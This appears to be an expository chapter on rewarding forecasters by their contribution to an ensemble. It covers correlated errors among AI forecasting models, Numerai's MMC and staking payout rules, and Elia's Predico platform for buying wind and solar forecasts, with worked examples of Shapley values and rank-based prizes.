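The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Suppose two bots give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 percentage points from the average of 70%, so the spread is 0.01 and the averaged forecast has a squared error of 0.09. If both bots had forecast 70%, adding the second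 would not have changed the averaged forecast or its error.

Several studies measure how far AI models' errors move together:

| Study | What it compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions | 0.77 |
| Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Six Claude and Qwen models on events after a cutoff date, using squared errors | 0.62 |
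| Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Small models from four families on quiz questions | 0.40 |
| *TimeSeek* (2026) | Ten AI forecasters against market prices, using absolute errors | 0.19 to 0.41 |

These figures measure somewhat different things, and the models in the first three studies could not search for news. Still, the figures suggest that a bot can add more to a market of people than to a group of other bots. Low correlation alone does not make a bot useful, however. In *TimeSeek*, the model whose errors were least like the market's also forecast poorly on the most uncertain questions.

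If $N$ forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces squared error as much as averaging

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

forecasters with independent errors. At Spiro's correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding a second model to the first cuts the squared error by 11.5%, and a third brings the total reduction to 15%. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.77, or 1.3, and could cut the error by no more than 23%.

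Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share a bias. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads always have the same error, yet neither has made a mistake. Part of the correlation in these studies must come from events that nobody could have predicted. The cause of the correlation matters when deciding whether to fix the models, but a sponsor gains little from averaging in another such model either way.

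In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic directly measured what each model contributes. They gave five models the results of searches for relevant news and had them answer 113 Metaculus questions. They then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination took two forecasts from a model Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

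They valued a model by how much the score fell when they chose the best team without it. On a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, removing the specially trained model by about 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. On a log scale with $b=100$, 1.7 points is worth about $1.18 per question and 0.1 points about 7 cents. The exact amounts are uncertain because the test had only 113 questions and they reported no margins of error.

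Copies of one model add even less. Begin and colleagues ran a market under the logarithmic rule with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, and using 40 copies didn't help. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the copies' mistakes unusually similar.

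They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

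Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor doesn't pay repeatedly for the same forecast, but traders can still count the same evidence twice. Suppose one bot reads a 90% test report and raises the forecast from 50% to 90%. A second bot reads the same report, mistakes the first bot's trade for independent evidence, and raises the forecast to 98.8%. With $b=100$, the second bot's expected loss is $12.7, so its owner would eventually learn to be more careful. In a self-resolving market, the owner might never learn, because a third bot with the same habit would confirm the mistake and the second bot would make a profit.

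## Numerai: paying models for what they add to an ensemble

Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, buys stock-market predictions from outside contributors and trades on a combination of them. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that Numerai managed more than $900 million in December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier, and plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. As in a market scoring rule, a contributor's pay depends partly on how much they improve a shared prediction. But contributors submit before a common deadline instead of trading in turn, so nobody gains by submitting first.

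In each round, contributors use data from Numerai to train models and submit a prediction for every stock. They can stake NMR, a cryptocurrency that Numerai created, on a model. Numerai averages the predictions, weighting each by its stake, and calls the result the Meta Model. Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, a model without a stake gets a score but has no weight in the ensemble and earns nothing. Scores depend on the stocks' returns over the next 60 trading days. A positive score earns more NMR, but if the score is negative, Numerai destroys some or all of the stake. New rounds open about five times a week, so a regular contributor has money in 64 unfinished rounds at once.

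Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* describes AI agents that do research, submit predictions, place stakes and learn from the results, while people design and supervise their work. Hedgeweek reports more than 100,000 sessions through Numerai's interface for outside agents. Not every session has to end in a submission, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the ensemble comes from agents.

### What Meta Model Contribution measures

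Numerai's main measure of a model's added value is Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. The calculation in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* has three steps:

1. Rank the stocks by the model's predictions and convert the ranks to a bell-shaped set of numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Do the same for the ensemble.
2. Subtract the part of the prediction that the ensemble already contains, which is the ensemble's prediction multiplied by the correlation between the two.
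3. Multiply what remains by the target, stock by stock, and take the average. The target is a measure of how well each stock did, shifted to have mean 0.

Let $c_p$ be the model's correlation with the target, $c_m$ the ensemble's, and $\rho$ the correlation between the model and the ensemble. If the target also has standard deviation 1, the three steps give

$$\text{MMC}=c_p-\rho\,c_m.$$

Suppose the ensemble's correlation with the target is 0.025.

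| Model | Correlation with target | Correlation with ensemble | Part the ensemble already contains | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.030 | 0.6 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| Distinctive | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0175 |
| Copy of the ensemble | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.0250 | 0 |

The distinctive model gets the highest score even though it is the least accurate of the three. To see why this makes sense, add a model $p$ to the ensemble $m$ with a small weight $\epsilon$. The ensemble's correlation with the target $t$ changes at the rate

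$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\text{corr}(m+\epsilon p,\,t)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=c_p-\rho\,c_m,$$

which is the MMC. With a weight of 0.1, the distinctive model raises the ensemble's correlation from 0.0250 to 0.0266 and the similar model raises it to 0.0263.

The order can change with larger weights. If the fund gave each model its best weight, the similar model would bring the ensemble to 0.0313 and the distinctive one only to 0.0306. MMC is therefore a good guide to small changes in the ensemble, but it can undervalue a model that should replace much of it.

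### How the payout rule changed

Numerai first paid for correlation with the target, a score it calls CORR. This didn't always reward useful models, because the fund doesn't trade directly on the ensemble's predictions. A program called an optimiser first turns them into a portfolio that meets risk limits. A model could earn well by relying heavily on a few features of the data, even though the optimiser removed most of those features' effect.

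In 2022 Numerai introduced True Contribution, which estimates a model's effect on the portfolio's returns. In the first version, Numerai calculated leave-one-out values by rerunning the optimiser without each contributor in turn. Contributors with small stakes always scored close to zero, and two people with the same predictions could get different scores if their stakes differed. Scores also depended on which stocks the fund already held.

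The final version used a derivative instead. If $s_j$ is the stake on model $j$, $p_j$ its predictions, $O$ the optimiser and $r$ the stocks' returns, then

$$\text{TC}_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\;r^{T}O\Big(\sum_j s_jp_j\Big).$$

Software that can differentiate through an optimiser calculates this for every contributor from one portfolio, much as FSOI values every weather observation without withholding any. Numerai repeated the calculation 100 times, each time setting a random half of the stakes to zero, and averaged the results. Two sets of 100 repetitions gave scores with a correlation of 99.5%. Identical predictions now received identical scores whatever their stakes, and models without a stake could also be scored. Numerai removed the effect of past trades by using a hypothetical portfolio that started with no holdings.

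True Contribution was closer to what the fund wanted to measure, but contributors couldn't calculate it themselves, and it changed with the optimiser's settings and the size of the fund. Staking on it was optional, and many large stakers chose only CORR. In 2023, Numerai complained that some of these stakers lost hardly any money even though their models persistently hurt the portfolio. Stakes had earned 30.65% on average over a year in which the ensemble and the fund did poorly.

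Numerai decided to return to MMC, which it had used before True Contribution. A new target already included most of the optimiser's adjustments, and the fund had started to publish the ensemble's predictions, so contributors could calculate MMC themselves. *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024) quotes two further reasons from the fund's announcement, that MMC was more stable and that the fund's performance had been most stable while it paid for MMC. The fund's performance is weak evidence for MMC, since markets and much else changed over the same periods.

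The original plan was to pay for MMC alone, but the rule that took effect in January 2024 kept some weight on CORR.

| Start of rule | Score that determines the payment |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | CORR, True Contribution or both, at the contributor's choice |
| January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC |
| January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC |
| November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC |

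The November rule is the current one. Numerai's *Scoring* describes NCORR and NMMC as versions of CORR and MMC that first remove from a prediction whatever a set of known signals can explain. The payment is the combined score multiplied by the stake. A contributor can gain up to 200% of the stake in a round or lose up to 100%. The large rise in the multipliers in August came with a new staking system, so payments did not necessarily rise as much.

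Numerai also planned to cut the profits, but not the losses, of models whose predictions change a lot between rounds, starting with the round that opened on 14 November. It measures this change, called churn, as one minus the correlation between a model's current and recent predictions, after removing known signals. A contributor keeps the whole profit if average churn is at most 0.1, and about 54% of it if average churn is 0.2.

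MMC may matter less than the multipliers suggest. Numerai doesn't rescale the target to a standard deviation of 1 when it calculates MMC. The targets described in Numerai's *Definitions* have five values, from 0 to 1, with half of all stocks at 0.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.22, so the actual MMC scores would be about 22% of those in the example. Under the August rule, the similar model would earn 3 × 0.030 + 15 × 0.015 × 0.22, or about 14% of its stake, and the distinctive model about 12%. The copy of the ensemble would earn 7.5%, despite adding nothing.

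If the example's figures were neutral scores, the similar and distinctive models would earn the same under the November multipliers for a target with a standard deviation of 1. For a target with a smaller standard deviation, the similar model would again earn more.

### The next improvement or the whole contribution

In a forum thread, *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, contributors objected to the emphasis on MMC. One argued that MMC measures whether giving a model more weight would improve the ensemble, but not how much the model has already contributed. If the ensemble predicted the target perfectly, every model would score zero, including those that made it perfect.

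The problem also arises when the ensemble is imperfect. Suppose only two models have stakes, their predictions are uncorrelated, and their correlations with the target are 0.03 and 0.01. With equal stakes, the ensemble's correlation is 0.0283. The better model has an MMC of +0.01 and the weaker one −0.01, so money moves towards the better model. The best split of the stakes is three to one, which raises the ensemble's correlation to 0.0316. Both models then have an MMC of zero, because no small change in their weights would improve the ensemble. But removing the weaker model would lower the correlation to 0.0300, and removing the better one would lower it to 0.0100. The Shapley values are 0.0258 for the better model and 0.0058 for the weaker one, which add up to the ensemble's 0.0316.

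In fact, the average MMC, weighted by stake, is always about zero. Let $w_i$ be model $i$'s share of all stakes and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the weighted average of the predictions, before it is rescaled. The weighted average of the models' correlations with the target is then $\sigma c_m$, and the weighted average of their correlations with the ensemble is $\sigma$. Therefore

$$\sum_i w_i\,(c_i-\rho_i c_m)=\sigma c_m-\sigma c_m=0.$$

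Apart from small effects of ranking and payment limits, a rule that paid only for MMC would only move money between contributors, however much the ensemble earned for the fund. Moving money this way is useful for adjusting the weights, but it leaves nothing to pay people for supplying the ensemble in the first place.

Numerai replied in the thread that a model with positive CORR and zero MMC has no unique information, so the fund and other contributors already know what it offers. Another participant suggested that past payouts had bought the existing ensemble. The first contributor answered that the ensemble needs new predictions every round, and that people would stop sending them if nobody paid.

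Some contributors wanted Numerai to remove each model from the ensemble before calculating its MMC. Numerai said that this would hardly change the scores, because most models have very small stakes, and that contributors couldn't calculate the new scores without seeing each other's predictions. Both points are reasonable, but they don't answer the objection about total contribution. Leave-one-out values give almost no credit for information that several people supply.

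CORR is a rough way to pay for this total contribution. It pays every accurate model something, but it pays for the same information each time someone stakes on it. Unlike payments under a market scoring rule, CORR payments can keep growing while the ensemble does not improve. This helps explain how stakes could earn 30.65% in a poor year.

Shapley values would divide a fixed sum without paying twice for the same information. Estimating them would take much less computation here than for training data, because Numerai could test different groups of models by averaging predictions it already has. But contributors could then gain by splitting their models across false names, which the present rule largely prevents.

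### What stakes prevent

A contributor who splits 10 NMR equally between two accounts with the same predictions earns the same total as with one account, because each payment is proportional to its stake. The ensemble doesn't change either. The false-name splits that raise Shapley payments therefore earn nothing extra here unless the contributor also stakes more.

Stakes also make it unprofitable to submit many random models and hope that some do well. If Numerai paid for good scores and ignored bad ones, someone could enter 100 random models and collect on roughly half of them. With stakes, the losses on the other half cancel the gains on average, and the contributor has to lock up the staked money for about 12 weeks.

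The new limits on gains and losses weaken this protection slightly. Someone could submit a prediction from one account and its opposite from another, with equal stakes. If the scores were +1.5 and −1.5, the first account would gain 150% of its stake and the second would lose only 100%. Under the August rule, which limited gains and losses to 100%, the two would have cancelled out. This trick is profitable only when scores are extreme enough to exceed the limit on losses, and Numerai could prevent it by making the limits equal again.

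Copying is harder to prevent. Contributors can't see each other's individual predictions, but Numerai gives everyone predictions from its own benchmark models. Someone who submits one of these unchanged can earn money from its correlation with the target. MMC discourages this only gradually, because a benchmark model's MMC falls as more people stake on it and the ensemble becomes more like it, while its CORR stays the same.

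Bad models lose their stakes, which reduces their weight in the ensemble, but this can take years. Restaked money goes through about four rounds a year. A model that loses 10% each round still has about 65% of its stake after one year, and takes more than five years to fall to a tenth. A wealthy owner can also keep adding money to the stake. In *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, one contributor complained that rich people with bad models controlled much of the ensemble, and wanted far higher multipliers to remove them faster. Higher multipliers would also make good models lose more of their stakes through bad luck.

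Numerai argues that it doesn't profit from contributors' losses because it destroys the NMR they lose instead of keeping it. Destroying the NMR removes the most obvious reason to set unfair rules, although a smaller supply could raise the value of the NMR that Numerai holds for payouts. Numerai still controls the target, the multipliers and the signals it removes before scoring. It used three different targets for payments in 2026. Rounds under way keep their old rules, but a contributor who spent months building a model for one target may have to start again for the next.

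### Skill without capital

The same stakes that discourage cheating give rich contributors a large advantage. Suppose one person's model earns 20% per round, but they can afford only the minimum stake of 0.1 NMR per round, or 6.4 NMR across 64 rounds. Another person's model earns 2%, but they stake 100 NMR per round, or 6,400 in total. Over 260 rounds, about a year, the first person earns 5.2 NMR and the second earns 520. The fund also loses, because it gives the worse model 1,000 times as much weight.

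Contributors also bear the risk that NMR falls in value. Numerai plans to allow stakes in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, but the payment rate it has described is only about a tenth of the rate for NMR. That may suit someone who dislikes the risk, but a person with little money to stake would earn even less.

Numerai could instead give weight to models with a good record and no stake. It already scores them, and contributors can't erase a model's past results. But contributors can create new models, so someone could enter 1,000 random ones for free and show the fund only the luckiest. It might be fairer to lend a small stake to promising contributors after checking who they are and counting all their models. These loans would resemble the vouchers that Abernethy and Frongillo suggested for people who couldn't afford a deposit in their market.

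### Finding what the ensemble lacks

MMC helps contributors decide what to work on because they can calculate it on past data before they risk any money. A model improves the ensemble only if its correlation with the target exceeds $\rho c_m$. In the example, a model that correlates 0.6 with the ensemble needs more than 0.015, while one that correlates 0.1 needs more than 0.0025. A new source of information can therefore be worth adding even if its predictions are poor by themselves.

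A good result on past data doesn't guarantee a good live score. kenfus (2025), who finished fourth for MMC in the 2025 season, reports in *Numerai* that kenfus's models did extremely well on past data but inconsistently in live rounds because of a subtle error in preparing the data. kenfus also concluded that decent accuracy was not enough for a positive MMC without a distinctive signal.

Numerai runs a second tournament, Signals, for people with their own data. Numerai's *Scoring* for Signals explains that the fund removes known signals, such as a company's size or country, from each submission before scoring it. A simple combination of well-known signals therefore leaves almost nothing to score. However, the fund keeps some of its existing signals secret, so a contributor may have to buy a dataset before finding out that Numerai already has the information.

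The main tournament used to hide which stocks its data described, so contributors couldn't add outside data. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026) includes real stock identifiers, so they can now look for information that the fund doesn't supply. Such information may become more important as AI agents take over the modelling. Agents that use the same data and follow the same public instructions are likely to build similar models and, like Metaculus's bots, add little to each other.

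AI agents can already do much of the technical work. NumeraiAgentBench, a community project, asks coding agents to enter the tournament with different amounts of guidance. In May 2026, according to NumeraiAgentBench's *Activity Feed* (2026), Claude Code combined seven models and raised correlation with the target on validation data from about 0.035 to 0.0857. But the agent then failed to submit its predictions for that round, so there was no live score to compare with the result on past data.

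## Predico: a grid operator that buys forecasts by accuracy and contribution

Elia, which runs Belgium's high-voltage electricity grid, buys forecasts much as Numerai does, but provides all the money itself and asks forecasters for no stake. It uses Predico, a platform developed by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. Predico grew out of a 2021 prototype, according to INESC TEC's *The platform that seeks to revolutionise the forecasting of energy production*.

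Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Suppose Elia expects 1,500 MW from offshore wind farms tomorrow afternoon and gets only 1,200. It then has to find 300 MW at short notice. If this costs an extra 100 euros per megawatt-hour, each hour costs an extra 30,000 euros. Unexpected surpluses are also a problem. Elia (2026) warns in its summer outlook that it may need last-resort measures on weekends with low demand, little wind and strong sun, when a large forecast error could leave more power than the grid can absorb.

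Grid operators usually buy forecasts under contracts with single companies. *Collaborative Forecasting Platform* (Carstens, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as expensive and opaque, with little incentive for the supplier to improve. On Predico, many forecasters predict the same output. For day-ahead forecasts, they have until 10:00 to submit a central forecast, a low value and a high value for every quarter-hour of the next day. The platform removes abnormal submissions and averages the rest, giving more weight to forecasters who were accurate over the last five days.

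### Half for rank, half for contribution

Predico's *Participation Rulebook* divides each month's money into two halves. The first goes to the five most accurate forecasters, who get 40, 27, 18, 10 and 5% of it. The second is shared out according to how much each forecaster contributes to the ensemble, measured by Shapley values or permutation importance. To calculate permutation importance, the platform shuffles one forecaster's past predictions so that they no longer match the right times, and measures how much the ensemble's error grows.

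Suppose the pot is 10,000 euros and three companies take part. A and B use the same weather data and nearly the same model, so their errors are almost identical. C uses different data, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Measured in percentage points of the wind farms' capacity, A and B each have an average squared error of 100, and C has one of 150. The best combination of their forecasts gives A and B a total weight of 0.6 and C a weight of 0.4, for a squared error of 0.36 × 100 + 0.16 × 150 = 60. The error would still be 60 if only A or only B were removed, but it would rise to 100 without C.

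Suppose Elia has a fallback forecast with a squared error of 200, which it uses if nobody submits one. C reduces the error by 50 if it joins first and by 40 otherwise, so its Shapley value, the average over all joining orders, is 43.3. A reduces the error by 100 if it joins first, by 90 if it joins after C but before B, and by nothing if it joins after B. A's Shapley value is therefore 48.3, and so is B's.

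To calculate permutation importance, suppose the ensemble splits the weight of 0.6 equally between A and B, and the wind farms' output has a standard deviation of 30 points. Shuffling either A's or B's forecasts raises the squared error from 60 to 204, while shuffling C's raises it to 348.

| Company | Rank half | Contribution half, by Shapley value | Contribution half, by permutation importance |
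|---|---|---|---|
| A | €2,353 | €1,726 | €1,250 |
| B | €1,588 | €1,726 | €1,250 |
| C | €1,059 | €1,548 | €2,500 |

To calculate the rank payments, we assume that A comes first, B second and C third. Because there are only three companies, they also share the money for fourth and fifth place in proportion to their own percentages.

C is the only company whose absence would make the ensemble less accurate, yet it earns the least from the rank half. Without B, C would have earned 2,015 euros from that half, so B's forecast reduces C's rank payment by almost half while adding nothing to the ensemble. Under Shapley values, B lowers C's payment by only 60 euros, and nearly all of B's money comes from A, whose forecast it duplicates. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) similarly distinguishes a model's rank from its contribution to an ensemble's accuracy.

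Permutation importance pays C more than the other methods do here, but the payments depend on how the ensemble divides the weight between A and B. If the ensemble used only A's forecast and ignored B's, its error would be the same, but A would get 3,462 euros, B nothing and C 1,538.

### Payment by rank alone

The rules no longer include payments for contribution. Predico's *Evaluation* describes a new scheme, introduced in June 2025, meant to reduce the effect of "lucky" days and reward people who forecast well all month. Predico's *Rewards*, the most recent version of the rules, lists only payments for accuracy. LF Energy's (2026) notice for a September 2026 talk about the platform also describes payments to suppliers for accuracy and doesn't mention contribution.

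According to Predico's *Elia Program*, Elia now pays 7,000 euros a month for each resource, such as a group of wind farms. This covers four equal pots, for central forecasts and for ranges, each over the next 24 hours and for the next calendar day. A pot for central forecasts pays out as follows:

| Payment | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Five best monthly averages | €280, €180, €125, €100 and €90 |
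| Sixth to tenth place for the month | €70 each |
| Eleventh place for the month | €25 |
| Five best forecasts each day, split 40/27/18/10/5% | €500 in total |
| Smallest peak error among the monthly top five | €100 |

If C came third every day and for the month as a whole, it would get about 2,000 euros, or 20% of the 10,000-euro pot, because the money for empty places goes into the daily prizes. Under the old rule, it would get 2,606 or 3,559 euros, depending on the contribution measure.

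The change also gives forecasters less reason to differ from one another. A newcomer can now do well by imitating the most accurate method, even if the ensemble already has several forecasts like it. With nine near-copies of A and one C, a plain average would have a squared error of 82.5, compared with 60 under the best weights. Predico's *Our forecasting models* still describes Shapley values and permutation importance as ways to find the most influential inputs, so Elia could use them to see which forecasters add something new and pay them a bonus.

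### Results after a year

Carstens and colleagues tested the ensemble on day-ahead forecasts of Belgian offshore wind and solar power. Its root mean squared error was 6 to 8% lower than that of the forecasts in operational use. The forecast ranges improved by 7 to 14% on a score that penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them.

Jungle, a forecasting company that takes part in Predico, reports in Gomes's *Powering Renewable Intelligence* that the platform has over 30 forecasters. In a trial from January to May, Predico's ensemble was 7% better than the existing offshore wind benchmark and 4.7% better than the best commercial forecaster on the platform. If both percentages refer to the same error measure, the best commercial forecaster was about 2.4% better than the benchmark. In that case, Elia could have had roughly a third of the improvement by switching to that forecaster,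 and the rest came from combining forecasts.

The prizes are small for a commercial forecasting company. A forecaster who came first in every ranking, every day, would earn 2,160 euros a month per resource, and one who always placed sixth to tenth would earn 280 euros plus any daily prizes. At the current rate, prizes for one wind and one solar resource would cost Elia 168,000 euros a year. That would be cheap if the forecasts prevented even six hours a year of the 300 MW shortfall described above. Other buyers have joined since the first trials. Predico's *50Hertz Program* offers the same monthly amount for wind and for solar forecasts in eastern Germany.

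### Keeping out copies and weak forecasts

Paying by rank makes it very profitable for a company to open extra accounts under false names. If B in the three-company example were a second account opened by A, A's income from the rank half would rise from 2,985 to 3,941 euros. Under Shapley values it would rise by only about 60 euros, and under permutation importance it would fall by almost 1,000. Predico's move to payment by rank alone has therefore made it more important to know who owns each account.

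Elia checks this mostly by hand. The original rulebook requires forecasters to apply by email, allows one account per person or organisation, and forbids several forecasts of the same quantity under different names. Applicants must also supply at least 30 days of past forecasts, and Elia may ask for a trial forecast. Cheats risk exclusion, non-payment and legal action, and Elia can remove a forecaster for any reason. These checks are practical with a few dozen participants, but they don't deal with honest companies that happen to use the same data and methods.

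The rulebook also contains an accuracy threshold that seems badly designed. Forecasters get no money if the percentage change in the market's accuracy since the previous month, divided by the percentage change in their own, is below 0.55. If the market improved by 10% and a forecaster by 20%, the ratio would be 0.5 and the forecaster would get nothing. The fraction may be upside down, but inverting it would still measure improvement instead of accuracy, so an excellent forecaster whose accuracy stayed the same could fail. The current reward rules don't mention this ratio.

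Payment by rank can also reward exaggeration. Suppose ten forecasters all expect output of 60% of capacity and each win 10% of the daily prize money on average. One starts reporting 70%. If output is above 65% on 35% of days, that forecaster comes first on those days and last on the others, and collects 0.35 × 40% = 14% of the daily money. The monthly prizes discourage this because exaggeration increases average error. They are worth more than the daily prizes, so the new scheme is probably an improvement in this respect.

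### Wagers and asking prices

Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, propose a market where each forecaster backs a forecast with a wager. The operator combines the forecasts, giving more weight to larger wagers, and later scores each one between 0 and 1. A forecaster who wagers $m_i$ and scores $s_i$ makes a profit of

$$m_i(s_i-\bar s)+U\,\frac{m_is_i}{\sum_j m_js_j},$$

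where $\bar s$ is the average score weighted by wager, and $U$ is what the buyer pays for the improvement over its own forecast. The first term moves money from worse forecasters to better ones. The second divides $U$ among those who beat the buyer's own forecast, and anyone else gets none of it.

In one of their examples, two forecasters wager 100 each, score 0.943 and 0.845, and share a $U$ of 1,000. The second loses 4.9 on the wager and receives 472.6 of $U$, for a net gain of 467.7. As with Numerai's stakes, a forecaster who split the wager between two names would earn the same total.

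But the formula doesn't measure how much a forecast adds to the others. If A, B and C wagered the same amount and scored 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93, each would get about a third of $U$, so A and B would again get two thirds together. If C scored slightly worse than the buyer's own forecast, it would get none of $U$, even if its different errors made the combined forecast much better.

*Budget-constrained Collaborative Renewable Energy Forecasting Market* (Gonçalves, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) instead lets sellers set a price for each data series, such as the wind speed at their site. The buyer states a budget, or how much it would pay for each level of improvement. The operator then fits a regression that drops unhelpful and redundant data and chooses the most useful series the buyer can afford. Sellers get their asking price only if the model uses their data.

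In a test on artificial data, eight useful series cost 10 cents each, and a duplicate of one of them cost 11 cents. With a budget of 50 cents, the market bought the five most useful series and reduced the buyer's error by 78%. A rival design that paid sellers using Shapley values gave the buyer all the data, with noise added because the budget was too low, and reduced the error by 61%. With a budget of a dollar, the new market bought all eight series for 80 cents and left out the more expensive duplicate.

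Under this design, A and B would compete. If A asked for 2,500 euros and B for 2,400, the buyer would choose B and A would get nothing. C has no close substitute, so it could ask for much more. But sellers have a reason to ask for more than their costs, because they receive exactly what they ask for. A seller could also copy a competitor's data and sell it for less. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest tracing where data came from to prevent this.

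In another test, on wind power in ten Australian zones, the market reduced errors by more than 10% on average. One zone's forecasts improved by about 25%, while another's became almost 2% worse even though it had paid for data. The second zone still earned more from selling its own data than it spent.

Such losses are possible because the price depends on the improvement the operator expects from past data. *Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Shapley-based markets, which it says mainly reward how well data explains the past. It proposes a market that also pays for performance on new data and lets forecasters come and go.

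### Paying more for the hours that matter

The original rulebook spreads the money equally over all quarter-hours, but says Predico may later pay more for critical periods, such as ramps, when wind power rises or falls suddenly. The current rules still weight each quarter-hour equally in the daily score. Squaring the errors makes large ones count more, and the 100-euro bonus rewards a small peak error, but neither depends on what an error costs the grid.

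A forecast can get a good average score by being vague about a ramp. Suppose output will fall from 1,000 MW to zero at either 10:00 or noon, with equal probability. A forecast of 500 MW for the two hours in between is always off by 500 MW, for a squared error of 250,000. A forecast that puts the whole drop at 10:00 or at noon has an even chance of being exactly right or off by 1,000 MW, for an average squared error of 500,000. The vague forecast scores better, but it never shows the sudden 1,000 MW loss that Elia has to prepare for.

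*Evaluating the Operational Skill of Deterministic and Probabilistic Wind Power Ramping Event* (Meng, Smet and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in forecasts for the Belgian offshore zone. A transformer, a type of neural network, had the best average scores of the models compared, largely because its forecasts were smooth, but a model that combines decision trees predicted most ramps better.

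Weighting by cost could change which forecaster earns the most. Suppose a day has 92 calm quarter-hours and four during a ramp. Forecaster X is wrong by 40 MW in calm periods and 150 MW during the ramp, while forecaster Y is wrong by 50 and 100. With equal weights, X has the lower root mean squared error, 49.7 MW against 53.0. Y does better if each ramp quarter-hour is weighted more than about 1.7 times as heavily as a calm one. Forecasters would then have more reason to pay for data that helps them time ramps, such as upwind measurements.

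Elia would have to set the weights without looking at the outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that output will fall by 1,000 MW and a 90% chance that it won't change. Under squared error, the best central forecast is a fall of 100 MW. If Elia multiplied the squared error by ten whenever output fell, the best forecast would become 0.1 × 10 × 1,000/(0.1 × 10 + 0.9) = 526 MW, and forecasters would earn more by overstating the expected fall. Elia could avoid this by announcing higher weights before forecasters submit, for instance on days when weather models give different timings for a storm or when Elia expects reserves to be scarce.
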